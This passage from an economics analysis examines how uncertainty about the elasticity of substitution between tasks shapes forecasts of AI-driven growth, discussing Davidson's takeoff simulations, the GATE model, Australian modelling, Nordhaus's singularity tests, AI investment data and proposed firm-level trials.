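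The mean can also depend almost entirely on an unlikely value of σ. At a σ of 0.9, the limit is a billion times initial output, so a 5% chance of that value adds 50 million to the mean. That figure is not realistic, because it assumes unlimited AI work. If AI did a hundred times as much of each automated task as people had done, a σ of 0.9 would give 56 times initial output, and the 5% chance would add only 2.8 to the mean. In the original example, the same cap on AI work lowers the mean from 17 to 11. Averaging over σ therefore requires a realistic estimate of how much work AI can do, even if most of the values drawn are low.

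With the hundredfold cap, using the average σ can instead overstate mean output when σ may exceed 1. If σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, mean output is 46 times its initial level, but the average σ of 1.25 gives 73 times.

### An even spread over which scale?

A forecaster with little evidence might treat every value in some plausible range as equally likely, but an even spread over σ isn't even over the substitution parameter ρ. *GATE* lets users choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2, or σ from 0.17 to 0.83. The midpoint of the ρ range is −2.6, which corresponds to a σ of 0.28, while the midpoint of the σ range is 0.5.

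The table applies three kinds of even spread to this range, again with 90% of tasks automated, unlimited AI work and idle workers.

| | Even over ρ | Even over σ | Even over the logarithm of −ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median σ | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that σ exceeds 0.5 | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that σ exceeds 0.32 | 40% | 77% | 73% |
| Median limit on output | 2.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean limit on output | 450 | 2,200 | 3,000 |

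In Jones and Tonetti's model with their business-sector inputs, growth eventually explodes if σ exceeds roughly 0.32. Spreading probability evenly over σ instead of ρ nearly doubles the chance of exceeding that threshold, even though it adds no new evidence about the economy.

The default ρ in *GATE* is −0.65, but drawing ρ evenly from the permitted range would make bottlenecks stronger than the default in 91% of simulations. The range also excludes any σ of 1 or more, including Caunedo and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of 1.34.

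Basing the distribution on a published estimate avoids the choice of scale, but the result depends on which study is used. Humlum's estimate of 0.49 for groups of workers within a firm, with a standard error of 0.09, implies a chance of about 97% that σ exceeds 0.32. Gechert and colleagues' preferred capital–labour elasticity of 0.3, with a much wider interval, implies a chance of about 45%. Neither study measured σ for tasks across the economy, so their standard errors leave out what is probably the larger uncertainty, how far the elasticity each one measured differs from σ. A reasonable distribution would be wider than Humlum's and would give some weight to values above 1.

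### Davidson's ten thousand simulations

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gave each input a conservative, best-guess and aggressive value, then ran the model 10,000 times with random draws. For each input, half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This keeps each input's median at the best guess even if the range extends much further on one side, which avoids the midpoint problem. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of 0.67.

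He also redrew most inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The next table shows how many years AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. The second column of results assumes that training such AI takes a median of about $10^{31}$ operations instead of $10^{36}$. The last column, from the model's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, shows how long world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

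| Percentile | Main simulation | Lower training requirements | Davidson's own judgement | World growth from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 | 12.2 |

The acceleration in world growth takes 4.7 years on average, about twice the median, because a minority of simulations take decades. Five years before full cognitive automation, world output doubles every 8.4 years in the median results. Two years before, it doubles every 2.4 years, which is growth of about 33% a year. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

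His own judgement spans a wider range than the simulation in both directions. He allows for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would shorten the transition, and for the time firms need to collect data, adopt AI and reassign workers, which would lengthen it. The model leaves out these mechanisms, so no distribution for σ could have produced the extra spread.

The simulated tails also depend on whether draws can fall outside each input's extreme values. Davidson's report describes these values as hard limits, but the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe them as 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of each input's draws outside them.

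*GATE* offers presets that set inputs to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile. These are useful scenarios, but setting every input to its 95th percentile doesn't give a 95th-percentile forecast. If growth depended on the sum of four independent, equally important, normally distributed inputs, there would be only about a one in 2,000 chance of growth exceeding the forecast with all four at their 95th percentile.

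*GATE* has an optional setting in which investors are uncertain about how far automation will go. They rule out possible paths as they see what AI can do, but they know ρ exactly, so the setting doesn't show how doubt about σ affects the forecast.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from σ

Davidson ranked his inputs by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. Training requirements and the FLOP gap mattered most for the speed of the transition, and the strength of bottlenecks in research came sixth. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Changing one input at a time can be misleading.

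Suppose AI will automate either 50% or 99% of tasks, σ is either 0.3 or 0.6, and all four combinations are equally likely. With unlimited AI work and idle workers, the limits on output are as follows.

| Automated share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 1,000 |

Varying σ changes output by a factor of about two when the automated share is fixed at 50%, but by a factor of about 140 when it is fixed at 99%. Two forecasters who chose these different shares would therefore rank the importance of σ very differently, even though both had calculated correctly.

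Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying everything together. It asks how much of the spread in outcomes would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of one input:

$$S_\sigma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[\ln Y \mid \sigma]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln Y)}$$

The numerator measures how much the average outcome varies with σ. In the example, learning σ would remove 30% of the variance in the logarithm of output, and learning the automated share would remove 53%. The other 17% comes from the interaction between them, since a high σ matters much more when AI automates nearly everything. Reporting only the 30% would understate the importance of σ, which contributes to 47% of the variance including the interaction.

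The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. Davidson ranked inputs by their effect on how quickly AI becomes able to do all cognitive tasks. A bottleneck might delay that capability only a little and still hold down GDP for years.

### Why σ and the pace of automation should vary together

Many simulations draw σ and the automation rate (x) independently. That can give the wrong probability of explosive growth even if both distributions are right. Suppose σ is 0.3 or 0.6 and x is 5% or 15% a year, with both values of each equally likely. The formula for steady automation, $x/(1-\sigma)$, then gives growth of 7%, 13%, 21% or 38% a year.

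Only the last of these is explosive, so the chance of explosive growth is 25% if the two inputs are independent. That chance rises to 50% if a high σ always comes with fast automation, and falls to zero if a high σ always comes with slow automation. Average growth changes much less, from 20% a year to 22% in the first case and 17% in the second.

Past growth gives a reason to expect a negative correlation between x and σ. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, US labour became 2.3% more effective each year, and automation contributed at least $x/(1-\sigma)$ of that. If people improved by 0.5% a year and automation accounted for exactly the other 1.8 points, then x must have been 1.26% if σ is 0.3, but only 0.72% if σ is 0.6. A forecaster who expects past automation to continue should therefore lower x whenever a simulation draws a higher σ. Automation then adds 1.8 points to growth in every draw,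 so σ has no effect on the forecast. Keeping x at 1.26% while varying σ would instead produce a range from 1.8 to 3.2 points, and the upper end would contradict the growth record used to make the forecast.

This is the same principle Davidson applied when he redrew combinations that contradicted what AI could already do. But it constrains only past values of x. Advanced AI could automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did, in which case past values of x/(1 − σ) would be a poor guide to future ones.

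For future automation, the correlation between σ and automation could have either sign. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, automation spreads to more tasks when σ is low, which suggests a negative correlation in the long run. The correlation could be positive if fast automation replaces whole occupations, because that would raise the single σ that best describes the economy. Forecasters should therefore report results for both a positive and a negative correlation. The main correlations Davidson lists are between investment, training requirements and the FLOP gap. He thinks he probably made them too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes.

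### Uncertain gains across tasks in Australia

σ can matter less than how unevenly AI improves different tasks. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, model the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Firms can give each task to a worker, to a worker using AI, or to equipment running AI, and they choose whichever costs least.

AI helps with some tasks much more than others. Lennox and Dixon represent this with Fréchet distributions, which allow a small number of very large gains. A lower value of the parameter α gives the distribution a fatter tail, making such gains more common. At the average exposure score for AI assistance, AI would be worth using on 64% of tasks if it cost nothing. It would be at least three times as productive as it needs to be to be worth using on 0.05% of tasks when α is 7, 0.4% when α is 5 and 3.7% when α is 3.

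With α = 5 and σ = 0.5, AI raises GDP by 29.8% over roughly two decades. People use AI on 46.7% of the tasks that workers did before, and equipment takes over another 9.1%. About a third of the GDP gain comes directly from higher productivity on tasks. The rest comes mainly from extra investment, so consumption rises by only 16.2%.

Lennox and Dixon (2026) then vary their assumptions in *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia*, and the GDP gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%. Lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the gain. Raising the elasticities, including σ, from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the gain by only 2.6 percentage points. Even the assumption about foreign demand matters more. The gain is 27.4% if AI adoption abroad leaves demand for Australian exports unchanged, and 32.6% if it raises that demand by 20%.

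It isn't surprising that σ matters little in this model, because few tasks become almost free. People still do 44% of the original tasks without AI and another 47% with its help. Firms can also switch a task from workers to AI when prices change, which makes the economy more flexible than a σ of 0.5 alone implies. With a fatter tail, more tasks would become extremely cheap, and σ would probably matter more. The result supports ignoring σ when AI mostly assists workers, but not when it replaces most of them.

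The distribution of gains is poorly known. The exposure scores come from language models' ratings of task descriptions, and they don't measure whether AI would make a suitable task 10% or 90% cheaper. Lennox and Dixon call for better measurement of those gains. The model also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of innovation.

### When σ dominates a forecast

Under steady automation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies growth by 1.75, and so does raising x by 75%. σ is therefore the larger source of uncertainty only if the forecaster knows x to within a factor of 1.75, and few do. If x is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, learning whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6 would remove only 11% of the variance in the logarithm of growth. If the two equally likely values of x are instead the historical 1.7% and the 49% at the low end of Tadepalli's conversion, it would remove 3%, close to σ's 2% share of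 the uncertainty in his simulations of AI research.

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.9, however, multiplies growth by seven, so a forecaster who can't rule out 0.9 has good reason to study σ further, even if x is very uncertain.

σ matters most when automation stops short of completion and AI work is plentiful, as in the example with limits of 2.7 and 32. It has no effect if AI does only as much of each task as people now do on the tasks left to them. In Davidson's example, automating half of all tasks then doubles output at any σ, because the displaced workers double the work done on the other half. With unlimited AI work, output rises eightfold at his σ of 0.67.

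Full automation also removes most of the influence of σ in the long run, so a forecast should include the probability of reaching it. Some models fix that probability in advance. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately assumes that AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, while *GATE* assumes that AI eventually does every task. Drawing σ at random in either model doesn't change its assumption about full automation.

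### Simulated ranges and people's expectations

Lennox and Dixon's modelled GDP gains average between 0.8% and 1.9% a year over twenty years. The executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or about 0.5% a year. That is below the modelled range, but the gap may reflect slow early adoption, since the survey covers only three years.

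Forecasts by economists who study AI vary far more than the results of these simulations. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% growth a year would add two to three percentage points to the usual American rate, more than Lennox and Dixon's highest result. Acemoglu expects higher productivity to add less than a tenth of a point a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of growth above 30% this century if AI can do most or all tasks. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median simulation goes from 5% to 20% growth in 2.4 years.

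The ranges from Lennox and Dixon's model and Davidson's barely overlap, even though both models treat tasks as complements and their central values of σ are 0.5 and 0.67. Lennox and Dixon model today's generative AI spreading through an economy where people still do most tasks, while Davidson models AI that eventually does all cognitive work and speeds up its own development. A forecaster who is unsure which to expect should give each model a probability before drawing values of σ within it. With a 70% chance on Lennox and Dixon's model and 30% on Davidson's, for example, median growth would stay in single digits, but the chance of explosive growth could be close to 30%.

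## Observations that would separate low from high elasticities

Better data could narrow the range of plausible values for the task elasticity (σ). But most commonly cited figures about AI and the economy depend on both σ and how many new tasks machines take over.

### Spending on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose computers do tasks that account for a small share of spending, and those tasks become $a$ times cheaper relative to everything else. Computers may also take on more work, so that their tasks have $N$ times as much weight in production as before. Their share of spending then goes from $s_0$ to roughly

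$$s_1 = N\,a^{\sigma-1}\,s_0$$

With no new tasks, a tenfold fall in price cuts the share to a fifth of its initial level if σ is 0.3 and to about a third if σ is 0.5. The share stays the same if σ is 1 and triples if σ is 1.5. New tasks raise the share whatever σ is.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for this pattern in 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which fits an elasticity somewhat below 1. But the combined share of six information-technology categories, such as internet services and telecommunications, rose in every period even as their prices fell. Consumers may substitute towards these services easily, or they may have found new uses for them.

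The same problem affects the income share of computers that Jones and Tonetti tracked, which rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

AI's share of spending is still rising, although its price is falling even faster. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US revenue from AI services rose from $68 billion in 2024 to $164 billion in 2025, while the price of AI output of a given quality fell about sixteenfold. The table shows how much the weight of the machines' tasks must have grown to produce these changes in spending. For computers, it assumes computing became a hundred times cheaper.

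| σ | Computers, since about 2000 | AI services, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 times | 17 times |
| 0.5 | 7 times | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.3 | 0.2 times | 1.1 times |

A rising share alone is therefore not evidence of a high σ. The AI figures would imply a σ of about 1.3 only if AI had taken on no new work in 2025, but firms were adopting it throughout the year. A σ of 0.3 would require the weight of AI's tasks to have grown 17-fold in one year, which seems too much.

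The error may be in the figure for the fall in price. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by benchmark scores, and they warn that better scores may not mean more valuable work. If the price of useful AI work only halved, the required growth would be about fourfold at a σ of 0.3 and 3.4-fold at 0.5, and it would be hard to distinguish the two elasticities with this test.

### The AI investment boom

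Investment in AI has grown substantially. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the planned expansion would cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of GDP than the canal, railway or electrification booms.

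These figures measure what firms spend on new equipment, so they are not comparable with the 3.0% income share, which measures what all existing equipment earns. If firms keep spending the extra 1.2% of GDP a year and earn an ordinary return on it, computers' income share should eventually rise by more than a percentage point, to around its late-1990s peak. If the data centres earn less than investors hope, the share will rise by less.

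A return to the peak would fit a σ of 0.3 if computers were doing many more tasks. AI's share of income after it stops taking on new tasks would be more informative. With a low σ, that share should fall as computing gets cheaper, but with a σ above 1 it should keep rising.

Fast growth during the boom is also weak evidence about σ, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its chips later make anyone more productive. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers up 37.4% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

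Official statistics also miss part of the AI sector. In an example from Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), the US company Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip it designed made abroad, then sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre buys the finished server for $50,000. The statistics subtract the full $50,000 as an import but don't record Nvidia's $30,000 contribution as an export. Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year.

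### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus also proposed six tests of whether the economy is approaching a "singularity", which he dated to when growth passes 20% a year. His model has only two inputs, labour and rapidly improving information capital. Growth explodes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

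Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests, drops the other three and adds new indicators.

| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital–labour elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate regularly |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
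| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped, could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | Dropped for now, no regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the positive results suggested to him that it was about a century away. In his simulation, growth passes 20% once capital receives 80% of income. Capital's share was rising by just under half a percentage point a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. He kept his conclusion when he published the paper in 2021.

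The capital share is a poor test of σ. In Nordhaus's model, better machines raise the capital share only if the elasticity is above 1. In the task model, automating more tasks can raise it at any σ. Jones and Tonetti fit its rise from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 with a σ of 0.3. Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the increase.

The Stanford lab finds "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Of its 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, chance would produce about 0.6 strong and 1.8 mild results. But the lab compares recent values with the level its trend line gives for 2010, so a trend that began long before generative AI can count as evidence. The two strong results are for capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software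 and research, and both continue such trends.

Productivity growth is a more direct sign of faster automation, but economists disagree about recent data. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of gains from AI in the figures available in March. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that output has grown about as fast as it did in 2013–2019, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. The slowdown could mean that AI has reduced the need for workers, but firms could also be cutting excess hours left over from the downturn. Even a clear gain from AI would not identify σ, because a higher automation rate (x) has the same effect on growth as a higher σ.

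### AI's share of the economy and labour's share of AI

*Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, proposes tracking two other quantities: the AI sector's share of all value added, and the share of the sector's costs that ultimately goes to workers anywhere along its supply chain, from chip design to power generation. If AI made up most of the economy and its supply chain needed almost no labour, the size of the workforce would no longer limit output.

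Korinek and McKelvey put the US AI sector's value added at $251 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. Even if the sector's supply chain needed no workers, labour's share of national income would hardly change, so measuring the supply chain directly could give a much earlier warning than the national figure.

According to the essay, no serious researcher has estimated labour's share of this supply chain. The Stanford lab already measures something close to it, the fraction of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up with owners of capital. That fraction is flat or slightly falling, so electronics production doesn't seem to be getting less dependent on workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also shows that government data on what industries buy from one another are detailed enough to trace whole supply chains. Korinek and McKelvey's accounts include about $11 billion of labour costs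 for AI services and data centres, but most of that figure is assumed, and it excludes the labour costs of making the chips.

High profits could make the supply chain look more automated than it is, because they lower labour's share of the price. In Epoch AI's example of a $50,000 server, suppose workers receive $3,000 of the $30,000 that goes to Nvidia and half of the other $20,000. Labour's share of the server's price is then 26%. If competition forced Nvidia to charge $20,000 less, labour's share would rise to 43%, although the same people would be doing the same work.

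The essay uses Britain's Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It cites a 2025 paper in which Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. If land had remained as necessary as before, rents should have risen sharply. The essay's inference is that steam power let coal replace wood and other products of the land, which removed the old limit on growth.

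The precedent supports the idea that escaping a bottleneck can speed up growth, but it doesn't show whether the elasticity was high or low. If output doubles while rents stay flat, land's share of income halves. That could happen because other inputs easily replace land (a high elasticity), or because coal replaces land in particular uses, such as supplying fuel (automation with a low elasticity). Britain could also import food and cotton grown on land elsewhere.

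The acceleration was also slow by the standards of AI forecasts. British output grew by only around 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, and growth still depended on workers. The essay acknowledges that labour has far more diverse uses than farmland, and that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

The two proposed quantities would show how close the economy is to growing without workers, which matters more for a forecast than σ. They are weaker evidence about σ, because AI's share can rise at any σ while AI is taking over new tasks.

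### Why growth figures take so long

In Jones and Tonetti's business-sector simulation, the paths to explosive growth and to stagnation look alike for about 75 years, because people still do enough tasks to hold growth back and the hardest tasks don't matter yet. In the computer-industry version, the paths separate by about 2060, but growth picks up long before then, so people would notice fast automation decades before they could tell how it will end.

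Distinguishing a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.5 would also take decades. Under the rough equation used earlier for the business-sector case, growth per person after 20 years is 2.4% a year at a σ of 0.3 and 2.7% at 0.5. If growth varies randomly by about two percentage points from year to year, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, about twice the difference between the two rates. That difference reaches two standard errors only after about 45 years.

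Faster automation would make the difference in growth visible sooner. At an x of 15%, growth is 21% a year if σ is 0.3 and 30% if σ is 0.5. But even faster automation could also produce 30% growth with σ at 0.3, so economists would still need to know how quickly machines were taking over tasks.

### Trials that record output

Experiments inside firms could show within a few years whether the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low or high. Existing workplace trials mostly record time saved or output, but rarely both. A better trial would introduce AI for different tasks at different times, in a random order.

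Suppose a company's offices spend equal time drafting reports and reviewing them, and AI can double the speed of either task. Some offices get the drafting tool first and others get the reviewing tool first, and each office later gets the other tool. The table shows what the company should see.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in output from the first tool, hours on each task fixed | 25% | 36% | 41% |
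| Further gain from the second tool | 61% | 47% | 41% |
| Gain from the first tool, staff free to rearrange their hours | 36% | 38% | 41% |
| Hours on the faster task, out of 40, when staff are free to rearrange | 15.2 | 17.2 | 20 |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is low and staff hours on each task are fixed, the second tool adds much more output than the first because it removes the remaining bottleneck. But if staff can rearrange their hours from the start, the first tool raises output by almost the same amount at a σ of 0.3 as at 0.6. The company should therefore keep the old timetable for the first few months and relax it later. Changes in output would help distinguish low from high σ in the first phase, and changes in how staff divide their hours would do so in the second.

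The trial would have to measure the speed-up on each task, the hours of everyone involved (including colleagues who check AI's work) and the value of finished reports to customers, since counting reports would miss changes in quality. The second tool might add more because staff had learned to use AI with the first one, and that learning would make σ look too low. To check for this, some offices could practise with AI on unrelated work before they get either tool.

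A trial at one company would measure substitution only within that company. The elasticity for an industry also depends on how customers respond, so researchers would need prices and sales from competing firms that adopt AI at different times.

### A public record of automated tasks

The best way to interpret spending shares would be to directly measure $N$, the growth in the machines' tasks. Computers' income share fits a σ of 0.3 if the weight of their tasks has grown about 18-fold since 2000, but fits 0.5 better if that weight has grown only sevenfold.

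Jones and Tonetti's record is a start, but it depends on a language model's judgement. In their printed instructions for the car industry, they tell the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated the task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. Their planned repeat runs would show how consistent the answers are, but every run could share the same bias.

A more reliable record would draw on company documents, equipment purchases and surveys of workers. For each task, it should include:

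- when machines took it over, and at what fraction of firms
- how many hours people spent on it just before that
- what it cost before and after
- how much of it firms used afterwards

Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task left to people, and they say future work could check this. The data on hours would test that assumption. The data on costs and quantities would allow a direct estimate of σ, because they show how much more of a task firms use when it becomes cheaper.

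AI companies could supply part of this record quickly. They already know what customers pay, and many can classify what customers use AI for. A company could follow existing customers' spending on a fixed set of uses, such as translating contracts, before and after a price cut. If σ is well below 1, those customers should spend less on translation in total, even if they translate more contracts. The company would need to exclude new uses and check that customers hadn't moved work to or from a competitor.
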